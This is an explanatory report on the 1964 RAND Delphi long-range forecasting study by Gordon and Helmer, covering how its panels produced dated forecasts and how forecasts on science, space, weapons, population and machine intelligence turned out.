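# The 1964 RAND Delphi long-range forecasting study and how its forecasts turned out

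## What was the 1964 study, and how did it arrive at its dates?

The RAND long-range forecasting study was a 1963–64 experiment in which 82 people, most of them engineers, scientists, mathematicians and economists, answered a series of questionnaires about the next fifty years. The questions covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Many of the forecasts included a year, such as 1986 for controlled fusion power.

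Theodore J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran the experiment and published it in September 1964 through the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California. RAND grew out of a collaboration between the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company just after the Second World War (Dayé 2020, *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*). Helmer, a logician who had taken his doctorate in Berlin under the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, had worked at RAND since 1946. Gordon was a consultant to RAND and an engineer at Douglas. According to the Millennium Project's biographical page, *Theodore J. Gordon*, he was Douglas's chief engineer for the Saturn S-IV, an upper stage for the Saturn I rocket.

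### Why RAND wanted forecasts, and why by questionnaire

Gordon and Helmer (1964) began *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* from the fact that governments already plan ten to fifty years ahead when they found schools, renew cities, buy weapons or pay for space exploration. They added that RAND's own advice inevitably rested on some picture of those decades. They thought that projecting recent trends usually worked fairly well for the first five or ten years. Beyond that, planners had to rely on intuition, so it made sense to collect it systematically from people who knew the field. By this argument, the forecasts were worth having if they were better than the casual guesses they would replace, even if they were not accurate.

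According to Dayé, the atomic bomb had made much existing military knowledge look obsolete, and scientists at RAND came to treat experts as a source of knowledge about the future. Members of RAND's Mathematics Division developed the Delphi method as one way to draw on that knowledge. Researchers using the method question experts separately over several rounds and, between rounds, give them an anonymous summary of the group's answers.

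An early trial of the Delphi technique was run about a decade before its results were published in 1962. Bernice Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, reports that seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. Their largest estimate was at first about 100 times the smallest, but by the fifth questionnaire it was only about three times the smallest. This convergence does not show whether the estimates became more accurate. Brown, who recorded and analysed much of the material for Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, calls it the first application of the technique to long-range forecasting.

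Gordon and Helmer's objections to an ordinary committee were psychological. In a meeting, a persuasive speaker can win with a weak argument, people cling to positions they have taken in public, and others move towards the majority opinion. Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had described these problems in 1959, and Gordon and Helmer quoted them at length. A respondent filling in a form alone could change an estimate without losing face. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that some pressure to conform remained, since everyone saw where the rest of the group stood, but they thought it was milder than in a meeting.

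### Panels, respondents and rounds

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 replied at least once. Just over half of these worked for RAND, 35 as staff and 7 as consultants. Of the 40 outsiders, 31 agreed to be named. They included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, who invented holography, the mathematician Richard Hamming, known for his error-correcting codes, and Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science. Clarke and another respondent, the writer Ferdinand Lundberg, had each written a book about the future, and the study's bibliography lists both.

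The 82 participants were 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, 9 social scientists, 5 writers, 4 operations analysts and one military officer. The breakdown has no entry for biologists or physicians, even though the Science panel went on to forecast dates for artificial organs, general immunisation against disease and the modification of genes.

Each of the six panels dealt with one subject and received four questionnaires, or rounds, about two months apart. The War Prevention panel answered its first in June 1963 and its last in January 1964. In all, 348 forms came back at least partly completed, an average of 14.5 per panel per round, although only seven people answered the Population panel's second questionnaire. Everyone received the questions for all six panels, with their own panel's on paper of a different colour. Anyone who also answered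 another panel's questions was counted as a member of that panel from then on.

### From opinions to dates

The Science panel is the fullest example of the procedure. Its first questionnaire was open-ended and asked members which inventions and breakthroughs they regarded as both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer chose this wording because they worried that extrapolating from existing technology would miss sudden advances. They hoped that asking what the world needed might catch a few of them, on the theory that need drives invention. The wording also made the list unlikely to include developments that nobody wanted or that nobody yet believed possible.

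They compiled 49 items from the replies. In the second round, each item appeared beside a row of time intervals that began short (1965–68, 1968–72) and grew longer (the last was 1997–2013), followed by a column for anything later than 2013. Respondents distributed 100 percentage points along the row according to when they expected the item to come into actual use. For gradual developments, such as synthetic food, this meant when their effect on society would no longer be negligible.

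Gordon and Helmer then reduced each row to a single year, the 50% date, by which the respondent thought the event had an even chance of having happened. Someone who put 50 of 100 points on the intervals up to 1997 would have a 50% date of 1997. The middle value of these years, the median date, became the panel's forecast, and the span holding the middle half of them was the quartile range. Because the last interval had no end, second-round dates such as 2033 or 2050 must rest on some extrapolation that Gordon and Helmer do not describe.

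For reliable weather forecasts, the median date was 1975 and the quartile range ran from 1972 to 1988, so a quarter of the respondents had a 50% date before 1972 and a quarter had one after 1988. Gordon and Helmer judged that this item and nine others had reached a reasonable consensus, but they gave no numerical threshold. In the third round, they announced all ten as settled and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to object. The announced consensus for weather forecasts was "not within 5 but within 35 years".

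That left 39 items. Gordon and Helmer chose 17 for further questioning at their own discretion and dropped the rest, so they had a considerable say in which forecasts the panel made. Instead of spreading points over intervals, respondents now named the years by which they thought each item had a 50% and a 90% chance of happening. Those whose 50% date fell well outside the bulk of earlier answers had to explain why. In the fourth round, Gordon and Helmer dropped more items and put the rest to the panel again, this time with the majority's view printed next to the minority's reasons.

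One item, the control of hereditary defects, went through this whole process. The table shows its results from the second round to the fourth, using figures from Gordon and Helmer.

| Round | What the item covered | Replies to the questionnaire | Median date | Quartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chemical control over heredity | 11 | 1993 | 1982–2033 |
| 3 | Chemical control over hereditary defects through molecular engineering | 18 | 2000 | 1989–2015 |
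| 4 | Feasibility, though not necessarily acceptance, of controlling some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 23 | 2000 | 1990–2010 |

The quartile range shrank from 51 years to 26 and then to 20. Over the same rounds, the event was redefined in ways that made it easier to bring about. Its scope narrowed from heredity in general to hereditary defects and then to some defects, and the requirement changed from actual use to feasibility. An easier event should, if anything, arrive sooner, but the median forecast shifted to a date seven years later. It stayed there in the last round, after the panel had read the minority's argument that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, could not reach it in the womb, and would first need a way to grow it outside the body.

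Gordon and Helmer conjectured that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, but they were even less sure what had shifted the median. The panel had also changed, as at least 12 of the 23 people who replied in the fourth round had not replied in the second.

The median date for the use of drugs to control personality moved much further, from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, over roughly four months. Gordon and Helmer suspected that people had read the original question in different ways, and the final version specified widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs other than alcohol. The study introduced new wording, new respondents and summaries of other people's opinions together, so their effects can't be separated using the figures.

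The Automation and Space panels produced dates in much the same way. The Weapons panel first dated each system under two assumptions, business as usual and a crash programme, and gave a single overall date only in the last round. Secrecy hampered this panel because only some members knew about secret projects, and they could not discuss them. The Population panel estimated birth and death rates. Gordon and Helmer used each respondent's estimates to calculate a population curve, then took medians. The War Prevention panel estimated the probability of a major war within 10 years and within 25, and rated 42 proposals for preventing one.

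### How to read the dates

In the published charts, each event has a bar that runs from the lower quartile to the upper and peaks at the median. The bar shows where the middle half of the respondents put their even-odds year, so it measures disagreement between experts. The final bar for hereditary defects runs from 1990 to 2010, but this doesn't mean the technique had a 50% chance of arriving between those years. If every member of a panel gave 2000 as the 50% date while believing that the event might come at any time between 1970 and 2100, the quartile range would shrink to a single point, even though each member was still very unsure of the date.

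The 90% dates come closer to recording the respondents' own uncertainty. For events with a median date by 2000, Gordon and Helmer found that the 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. Counting from 1964, an event with an even chance of happening by 2000 would reach a 90% chance only around 2029. Respondents also disagreed more about more distant events. The quartile range was on average about as wide as the number of years to the median date. For an event expected in 2000, it would typically run from 1988 to 2024, so the 20-year range for hereditary defects was fairly narrow.

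Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the panel was well calibrated, about half of the events should have happened by their 50% dates, and the rest later or never. A single event that missed its 50% date is therefore weak evidence against the panel, but a long run of misses is stronger evidence.

### What Gordon and Helmer claimed for the results

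Gordon and Helmer wrote that "no claims are made, or can be made," for the reliability of the predictions. They called the outcome of the experiment "in no way" spectacular and thought it only mildly successful. They cautioned that the respondents were few and unevenly expert, and that unforeseeable breakthroughs might intervene. A study of this kind, they said, could not be expected to uncover the unexpected, only to narrow down the dates of developments that people in 1963 could already extrapolate from what they knew. One respondent went further and commented that nobody can successfully predict the future, because it depends on discoveries not yet made.

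They also distinguished forecasting, by which they meant mapping out possible futures, from predicting a single one, but they did not always keep to this. Two short chapters combine the panels' results into pictures of the world in 1984 and in 2000, and leave out that the dates marked only even odds. The final median date for personality drugs was 1983, so about half of those who answered thought the chance would reach 50% only after that year. In the picture of 1984, the use of such drugs "will be widespread and widely accepted".

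## How many of its forecasts came true, and how close were the dates?

Nobody appears to have published a full scoring of the 1964 forecasts against events up to 2000. Partial assessments exist, and the men who ran the study wrote the two most detailed ones, but none gives a rule for what counts as a success.

### Published assessments

The most favourable account is Helmer's. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (Helmer, 1977) reported that the Institute for the Future, which he had helped to found, had checked some earlier Delphi forecasts. Of the events given, say, a 60% probability of happening by the time of the review, about 60% had happened. That would be good calibration, but Helmer did not say how many events the institute had checked or how it had judged them. His source was Robert Ament's comparison of the 1964 study with a similar one from 1969, published in *Futures* in 1970.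 Only six of the fifty years had passed by then, so a review at that date could test only the nearest forecasts, and not those for fusion power, weather control or a landing on Mars.

In *The Delphi Method*, written more than forty years after the study, Gordon listed 13 forecasts as "on target" and five as "big misses". The misses were fusion power, general immunisation, limited weather control, a crewed landing on Mars, and a world population below 6 billion in 2000. That is 72% on target, but Gordon called his review cursory and did not compare the forecast dates with the actual ones. Apart from the Mars and population forecasts, everything he listed comes from the first 19 items on the Science panel's chart, which the panel expected by 2000. The three he left out were a reformed physical theory, mining of the ocean floor, and a tenfold rise in the share of psychotic patients whom treatment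 could help.

His wording also made some of the forecasts easier to count as correct. The panel had predicted reliable weather forecasts, but he credited it with "more reliable" ones. It had predicted both X-ray and gamma-ray lasers, but he listed only X-ray lasers. He also reduced the widespread use of drugs to change personality to "psychotropic drugs", which psychiatrists were already prescribing in the 1950s.

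Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND, also gave examples without counting the successes and failures. She named oral contraception and artificial organs among the successes, and population and gravity control among the failures. She attributed gravity control to a single panellist, but the Science panel as a group gave it a median date before 2100. Gordon and Helmer themselves suggested its military use to lift enemy troops off the ground.

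### A check of 32 forecasts

The table below covers forecasts from the Science, Space and Weapons panels. It includes forecasts for which Gordon and Helmer printed a final median date as a number, if that date has passed, and forecasts they included in their pictures of 1984 and 2000. If a forecast has no printed date of its own, its deadline is the year of the picture. The table counts repeated claims once and omits claims too vague to judge, such as reliable weather forecasts and better anti-submarine warfare.

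The verdicts are this report's own, not a published score. "Met" means that what the forecast described had come about by the date given. If the panel forecast only feasibility or a laboratory result, that was enough. "Demonstrated" means that someone had made the technology work, but not in the form or on the scale described.

| Panel | Forecast | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
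| Science | Simple, cheap fertility control, such as an oral contraceptive | 1970 | US regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960 | Met |
| Science | New materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | Manufacturers were selling carbon fibre by the late 1960s | Met |
| Science | Widespread, accepted use of drugs to change personality | 1983 | Doctors prescribed tranquillisers and antidepressants widely, but to treat illness | Demonstrated |
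| Science | Desalinated sea water helping agriculture | 1984 | Gulf cities drank it, but it cost too much for most farms | Demonstrated |
| Science | Organ transplants common practice | 1984 | US surgeons were transplanting thousands of kidneys a year | Met |
| Science | Artificial organs common practice | 1984 | Pacemakers were routine, but artificial hearts were experimental | Demonstrated |
| Science | Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No power station runs on fusion | Not met |
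| Science | Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 | Cloud seeding yields modest extra rain or snow from suitable clouds | Not met |
| Science | General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Vaccines still target particular diseases | Not met |
| Science | Feasible control of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | French doctors reported success with an inherited immune disorder in 2000 | Met |
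| Science | Primitive artificial life, at least self-replicating molecules | 2000 | Chemists made self-replicating molecules in the 1980s | Met |
| Science | Synthetic protein as a new food source | 2000 | Protein grown from a fungus went on sale in Britain in 1985 | Met |
| Science | Large-scale ocean farming | 2000 | Fish and seaweed farms spread, but supplied far less than the fifth of the world's food that the panel had specified | Demonstrated |
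| Science | New mineral raw materials from the oceans | 2000 | Companies mined diamonds off Namibia, while deep-sea mining remained at the trial stage | Met |
| Science | Breeding of intelligent animals for low-grade labour | 2020 | Navies trained dolphins, but nobody bred a workforce of apes or cetaceans | Not met |
| Space | Unmanned inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 | A Soviet spacecraft first intercepted and destroyed a target in 1968 | A year late |
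| Space | Global satellite communications | 1968 | Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 | A year late |
| Space | Crewed inspection of satellites | 1970 | Gemini 10's crew visited a dead target vehicle in 1966 | Demonstrated |
| Space | Permanent lunar base | 1984 | The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972 | Not met |
| Space | Crewed fly-bys of Mars and Venus | 1984 | Only robotic probes went | Not met |
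| Space | Deep-space laboratories | 1984 | Crewed laboratories stayed in low Earth orbit | Not met |
| Space | Nuclear and ion engines becoming available | 1984 | NASA had run nuclear rocket engines on the ground and ion engines in orbit | Demonstrated |
| Space | Mining and manufacture of propellants on the Moon | 1990 | Nobody has done it | Not met |
| Space | Crewed landing on Mars | 2000 | Nobody has done it | Not met |
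| Space | Permanent unmanned research stations on Mars | 2000 | The Viking 1 lander worked from 1976 to 1982 | Demonstrated |
| Space | Commercial ballistic transport around the globe | 2000 | No company has offered it | Not met |
| Weapons | Small tactical nuclear weapons | 1984 | The US Army fielded one for infantry in 1961 | Met |
| Weapons | Non-lethal biological weapons | 1984 | The United States developed incapacitating agents, then renounced biological weapons in 1969 | Demonstrated |
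| Weapons | Light, rocket-type personal weapons | 1984 | A US company sold rocket-firing pistols in the 1960s, but they did not catch on | Demonstrated |
| Weapons | Directed-energy weapons | 1984 | US lasers shot down targets in tests | Demonstrated |
| Weapons | Effective ground-launched defence against long-range missiles | 1984 | A US test interceptor hit a dummy warhead in 1984 | Demonstrated |
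| Weapons | Air-launched and beam defences against long-range missiles | 2000 | Development programmes had produced no working system | Not met |

Eight of the 32 forecasts (25%) were met by their dates if success means practical use. Counting the 11 others that had only been demonstrated raises the total to 19 (59%). Both figures are accurate, so a writer could cite the lower one to dismiss the study or the higher one to praise it.

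Even the lower count is a little generous. The pill and small tactical nuclear weapons existed before the panels met, so those forecasts needed little foresight. A stricter judge might also refuse to count fungal protein as synthetic or offshore diamonds as a new raw material, leaving six forecasts met. Ocean farming is hard to score because Gordon and Helmer included it in their picture of 2000 but elsewhere in the same report placed it early in the next century.

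### How close were the dates?

The near-term space forecasts were close. Satellite interception and global satellite communications each came a year after the median date, inside the quartile range. The Moon landing is not in the table because it is in neither picture and Gordon and Helmer gave its date only as a bar on a chart. But the events on that chart are in order of median date, and the landing is between items dated 1968 and 1970. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Gordon and Helmer thought the Space panel agreed so closely about the next 15 years because space specialists had a fairly firm timetable and expected to keep to it, so these forecasts were partly based on existing plans.

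The most accurate long-range date was 2000, for the control of hereditary defects. In April of that year a team in Paris reported that it had restored the immune systems of infants with a severe inherited disorder, though some children treated this way later developed leukaemia. The doctors removed bone-marrow cells, inserted a working gene and returned the cells. They did not need to reach an embryo in the womb, although a minority of the panel had thought this would be unavoidable.

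The big scientific misses were off by decades. Fusion power is now 40 years past its median date, regional weather control 36 and general immunisation 32. The upper quartile for all three was 2000, so three-quarters of the respondents thought each had at least an even chance of happening by then.

### Were the panels well calibrated?

Most forecasts taken from the study's pictures of 1984 and 2000 are a poor test of calibration, because their median dates could have been well before those years. That leaves 13 forecasts with their own printed median dates. Three came true by those dates, or five if demonstrations count, whereas six or seven would be expected if each had a 50% chance. If the 13 events were independent, a perfectly calibrated panel would get five or fewer about 29% of the time, and three or fewer about 5% of the time. The median dates look too early, but the sample is too small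 to be sure.

Gordon and Helmer did not print the 90% date for each event, but most were between 1.6 and 2.0 times as far from 1964 as the matching 50% dates. Even at 2.0 times, the ten events in the table with a printed median up to 1994 should each have had at least a 90% chance of happening by 2024. Six have happened, if personality drugs count, but fusion power, weather control, general immunisation and lunar propellants have not. If the panel were well calibrated, we would expect about one failure in ten. Four or more failures would happen by chance only about once in 80 trials, again assuming independence. This suggests the panel was overconfident that the events would happen at all.

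Treating the forecasts as independent is a strong assumption, particularly for space. The lunar base, the planetary fly-bys, the deep-space laboratories, the lunar propellant works and the Mars landing all needed governments to keep funding human spaceflight on the scale of Apollo, but NASA's share of US federal spending fell from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% by the mid-1970s. If each forecast had even odds, all five would fail only once in 32 trials if they were independent, but half the time if one budget decision governed them all. They are better treated as one large mistake about politics than as five about engineering. Counting them once changes the results for the whole table to 8 out of 28 met (29%) and 19 out of 28 at least demonstrated (68%).

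The same excuse does not apply to fusion, weather control or immunisation. Different scientists worked on these problems with different funding, and the obstacles were mostly physical and biological.

The War Prevention panel's forecast is even harder to score. Its median probability of another major war was 10% within ten years and 20% within 25 years, although the summary at the front of the report gives the second figure as 25%. No such war came, but that was the more likely outcome under either figure, and would also have been if the true risk had been 2% or 40%.

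### Population

The population forecasts are easier to check because they are numbers. The Population panel's median figures were 4.3 billion people in 1984, 5.1 billion in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. United Nations estimates put the actual population at about 4.8 billion in 1984 and a little over 6.1 billion in 2000. The world passed the panel's figure for 1984 in about 1978 and its figure for 2000 in about 1988. It reached 8 billion in November 2022, 78 years ahead of the forecast. The UN's 2024 projections put the population in 2100 at about 10.2 billion, after a peak in the 2080s.

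The panel expected the world's population to grow by about 2 billion between 1963 and 2000, but it grew by nearly 3 billion. The error in the forecast total for 2000 was only 17% because the 1963 population made up most of that total.

Gordon and Helmer knew that the panel's population figures were well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The respondents expected people to accept birth control, and most thought food shortages would slow the fall in death rates. Birth rates fell, but too slowly to match the forecast, and the world's death rate fell by almost half between the early 1960s and 2000. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic about the population levelling off if they had questioned it for another round or two.

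In 1958, UN demographers had already published a medium projection of about 6.3 billion people for 2000. This conventional projection was more accurate than the panel's judgment over nearly four decades, although Gordon and Helmer thought such methods were fairly reliable for only five to ten years.

### Comparison with *The Year 2000*

The closest comparison is with *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted it as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% passed (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). The experts differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred, so this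 score also depends on who does the rating.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) put the success rate at about 80% for computers and communication and at 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. The 32 forecasts above leave out computing, so they are more fairly compared with Albright's weaker fields. The results are then similar, though the range of 25% to 59% is wide. Some of the failures were similar too. The 1964 panels had considered ground-based missile defence and human hibernation, which were among the worst-rated forecasts in the 1967 book.

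The two groups of forecasters had claimed different things, however. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, and calls them hugely overconfident. A second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports his reading. Kahn and Wiener suggested even-money bets on these, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83%, so the main list should have been likelier still. The 1964 panels had claimed only even odds at their median dates, so a success rate near half would have matched their claim. Their 90% dates, however, suggest a similar overconfidence.

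## What did it forecast about machine intelligence, and what happened?

The forecast that a machine would score above 150 on IQ tests by 1990 developed from a much broader question. In the second round, Gordon and Helmer asked the Automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The upper quartile of the answers was "never", so about a quarter of the respondents thought the chance of this would never reach 50%.

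In the third round, the question was instead about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median date was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985–2025. People could still disagree about what "comprehends" meant, so in the fourth round Gordon and Helmer defined the term by behaviour. The machine had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, whether or not it understood them. The median moved to 1990 and the quartile range narrowed to 1984–2000.

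Gordon and Helmer offered this item as an example of what better wording could achieve, and wrote that the figures "speak for themselves". But the figures are answers to different questions. A machine could score very high on IQ tests without being the most significant intelligence on earth, so someone could have answered "never" in the second round and 1985 in the third without changing their mind. The new definition in the fourth round may similarly have changed the answer of anyone who had taken "comprehends" to require real understanding.

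The panel's membership also changed between rounds. Panelists returned 10 questionnaires in the second round, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth, so at least nine of the final respondents had not answered the original question. The published participation figures imply that 26 people served on the panel at some point and that only four of them answered all four questionnaires.

Some panelists may have been persuaded between the last two rounds. Before answering the fourth questionnaire, the panel read a minority's argument that the machine would arrive within 20 years because researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. The lower quartile then moved by only one year, while the upper quartile became 25 years earlier. As with the personality drugs, the figures can't show why most of the late dates disappeared.

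The Science panel also considered the original question, in almost the same words. In the third round, Gordon and Helmer announced the panel's consensus that computers would not become the most significant source of intelligence for decades, if ever, and they did not ask the question again. The forecast was right about the first few decades. The rest is hard to judge because the panel never specified how to compare the significance of two kinds of intelligence.

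### When did a machine score above 150?

The forecast was less fanciful in 1964 than it may sound. Around that time Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that solved the kind of picture analogies used in intelligence tests, but someone first had to describe each drawing to the computer as a list of points and lines. Programs that could read the questions without this help came much later.

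The first score above 150 came from a test without pictures. In *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test*, the psychologist Eka Roivainen (2023) reported that ChatGPT had a verbal IQ of 155 on five parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard test that psychologists give in person. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy et al., 2024) found that leading models scored in the top 2% of people on verbal comprehension but in the bottom 10% on reasoning about pictures.

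AI models soon got better at test questions that use pictures. In April 2025 the journalist Maxim Lott, who runs the website Tracking AI, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 136 on the online puzzle test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. That test can't show whether the forecast came true, because its scale stops at 145.

The usual objection to such scores is that a model may have seen the questions and answers in its training data. On a second test, which Lott had kept off the internet, o3 scored 116, 20 points lower than on the first. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap is large enough to take the objection seriously.

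More recent results on unpublished puzzles are harder to explain that way. In the ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). The puzzles closely resemble those in IQ tests, though the percentages are not IQs.

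A second objection concerns what an IQ of 150 means. An IQ score compares one person with others of the same age, and on the Wechsler scale only about one person in 2,300 scores above 150. The publishers of the edition Roivainen used set its norms by testing 2,450 people, and would have expected about one of them to score that high, so scores at that level are rough even for humans. A single number is informative because people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others. The models of 2024 did not fit that pattern, since they did extremely well on the verbal parts and very poorly on the picture parts.

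This second objection matters more for judging how intelligent the models are than for judging the forecast, whose final wording required only the score. A fair date for the outcome is 2023 if only the verbal questions count, and 2025 or 2026 if the machine must also handle the diagrams. These dates are 33 to 36 years after the median forecast. The quarter of the panel who answered 2025 or later in the third round came closest.

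### The other computing forecasts

Gordon and Helmer printed median dates for only a few of the Automation panel's 25 items. For the rest, as with the Moon landing, the table gives the limits on the date implied by the order of the items on the chart. The verdicts, again, do not come from a published scoring of the forecasts.

| Forecast | Median date | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated look-up of legal information | 1974–79 | Lexis, a searchable database of US law, opened in 1973 | On time |
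| Direct links from stores to banks to check credit | 1974–79 | US card networks began electronic authorisation in 1973 | On time |
| Automated rapid transit | 1974–79 | San Francisco's computer-controlled trains began running in 1972, with attendants aboard | On time |
| Electronic artificial limbs and aids for the blind | 1979–90 | Electrically powered arms and implants for the deaf were on sale by the mid-1980s | Roughly on time |
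| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990–2010 | Newspapers went online in the 1990s, but people read them on screens | Roughly on time |
| Language translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Fluent general translation arrived in about 2016 | About 40 years late |
| Widespread robot services, including housework | 1979–90 | Robot vacuum cleaners became popular after 2002, but few homes have a robot for general housework | Decades late |
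| Automated highways and adaptive car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, on ordinary roads | At least 10 years late |
| Extending intelligence by linking brain and computer | 2010 | Implants restore lost abilities | Not yet met |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–90 | Programs could do some of this in the 1970s | Too vague |
| Automatic decisions at management level | 1979 | Companies automated many decisions over several decades | Too vague |
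| Computers with "motivation by education" | 1979–90 | There is no agreed test for this | Too vague |
| Centralised, possibly random, wiretapping | 2024 or later | Leaked documents revealed bulk surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013 | Early |

Most of the forecasts that came true on time needed computers to store, search or send records, or to control trains on a fixed track. Most of the late ones needed machines to handle ordinary language or cluttered surroundings. The minority who expected an early high-IQ machine had assumed that researchers would solve general pattern recognition by the mid-1980s. But computers became good at recognising everyday objects in photographs only after 2012, when researchers began to train large neural networks on millions of images. Similar methods later improved translation, driverless cars and the models that have been given IQ tests.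 Like the failed forecasts for human spaceflight, these misses largely share one cause, which here was underestimating how hard perception and language would be.

The Science panel expected automatic translation in the early 1970s, even sooner than the Automation panel did, and Gordon and Helmer included translating machines in their picture of 1984. But in 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding stopped. Computers still translated narrow kinds of text, such as Canadian weather bulletins starting in 1977. Google's switch to neural networks in 2016 made fluent machine translation common for widely used languages. Bauman correctly lists automated translators among the predictions that came true, but they came much later than the Science panel expected.

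The medical forecast could be judged either a success or long delayed. Some panellists were sceptical because some symptoms are hard to quantify, and because bacteria and viruses adapt, so the rules for diagnosis would need constant revision. Yet one of the best early programs, MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, dealt with bacterial infections. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists rated its treatment advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's own experts, but hospitals did not adopt it.

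If the panel meant a machine that could work through a difficult case better than a doctor, the evidence is much more recent. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Simulated patients are easier to manage than real ones, but the task is far closer to a doctor's work than MYCIN's was. The panel's wording, "automated interpretation of medical symptoms", covers both programs, even though they are more than 40 years apart.

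The problem with the item on cars is that it combines two forecasts, one for automated highways and one for adaptive autopilots. A consortium demonstrated an automated highway near San Diego in 1997, with cars following magnets in the road, but governments did not build such roads afterward. Cars that adjust their speed to the traffic ahead went on sale in the 1990s, and a generous judge could count them as adaptive autopilots and mark half of the item as met.

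Both the Science and the Automation panels forecast a direct link between brain and computer that would extend human intelligence. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that anyone had suggested it. The median dates were 2020 and 2010 respectively, but members of each panel disagreed widely, with quartile ranges of 1990 to "never" and 1985 to 2600. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes that let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech by attempting to move or talk. Doctors use these implants to replace abilities that patients have lost, but nobody has shown that such a link makes a healthy person more intelligent.

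### Unemployment from automation

Almost all of the Automation panel thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, while the majority thought suitable measures would prevent severe disruption. Of the forecasts the panel put dates on, the most alarming was that automation of office work and services would displace 25% of the then-current workforce, with a median date between 1974 and 1979.

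The worry was common at the time. In *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion*, another RAND paper, the mathematician Bellman (1964) warned that automation was taking over more and more routine occupations and that people would have to move into personal and professional services. He wanted the country to face the problem at once instead of hoping it would take care of itself. One of Gordon and Helmer's respondents disagreed with the premise, writing, "There is no relation between level of technology and level of employment." The same respondent thought technology was changing no faster than it had for the previous hundred years.

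For the period the panel had in mind, the dissenter was closer to the truth. The United States had nearly 30 million more people in work in 1979 than in 1964, and unemployment was 5.8%, up from 5.2%. By 2000 it had fallen to 4%. Machines eliminated many jobs, including most of those at telephone switchboards, but new ones appeared, many in the services Bellman had pointed to. The 25% forecast failed if it meant that a quarter of workers would be unemployed. If it meant only that they would have to change occupation, it is much harder to check, because people change occupation for many reasons.

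The panel also rated ten possible remedies for their effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. The three ratings tended to go together, perhaps because the respondents expected governments to choose sensibly, or because they found it easy to believe in what they liked. Creating new types of employment and retraining people were rated highest. A 20% cut in the working week was an exception, as the panel doubted that it would do much good but gave it a moderate to high chance of being adopted. The normal full-time week in the United States is still about 40 hours. The panel also gave a moderate chance to a law lowering the retirement age by five years, but in 1983 Congress voted to raise the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67.

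Of the remedies, the panel rated lowest a law to protect household and service jobs from automation, which it considered undesirable and close to useless. Gordon and Helmer nevertheless suggested in their own comments that services might need such protection. They were more pessimistic than most of their panel, and expected that only the ablest people would be needed to run an automated economy and that most of the population might become "economically useless" while goods were plentiful.

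As a longer-term answer to this, the panel forecast international agreements that would guarantee everyone in the world a minimum standard of living, paid for by automated production. The median date was 2024. No such agreement exists, though Bauman notes that a few countries have experimented with basic incomes.

The panel expected mass displacement of workers because it thought machines would soon do most office and service work. Employment has instead stayed high for sixty years, which is strong evidence against the panel's timing but weaker evidence against its reasoning. For most of that time machines could not do most of this work, so the period gives little evidence about what happens to employment when they can.

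## What did it show about using expert panels to forecast?

Gordon and Helmer meant the study to test the Delphi method as well as to produce forecasts. They could not check the forecast dates in 1964, so they measured how closely the respondents agreed, how much their agreement changed between rounds, and how sure the respondents were.

### Agreement and confidence

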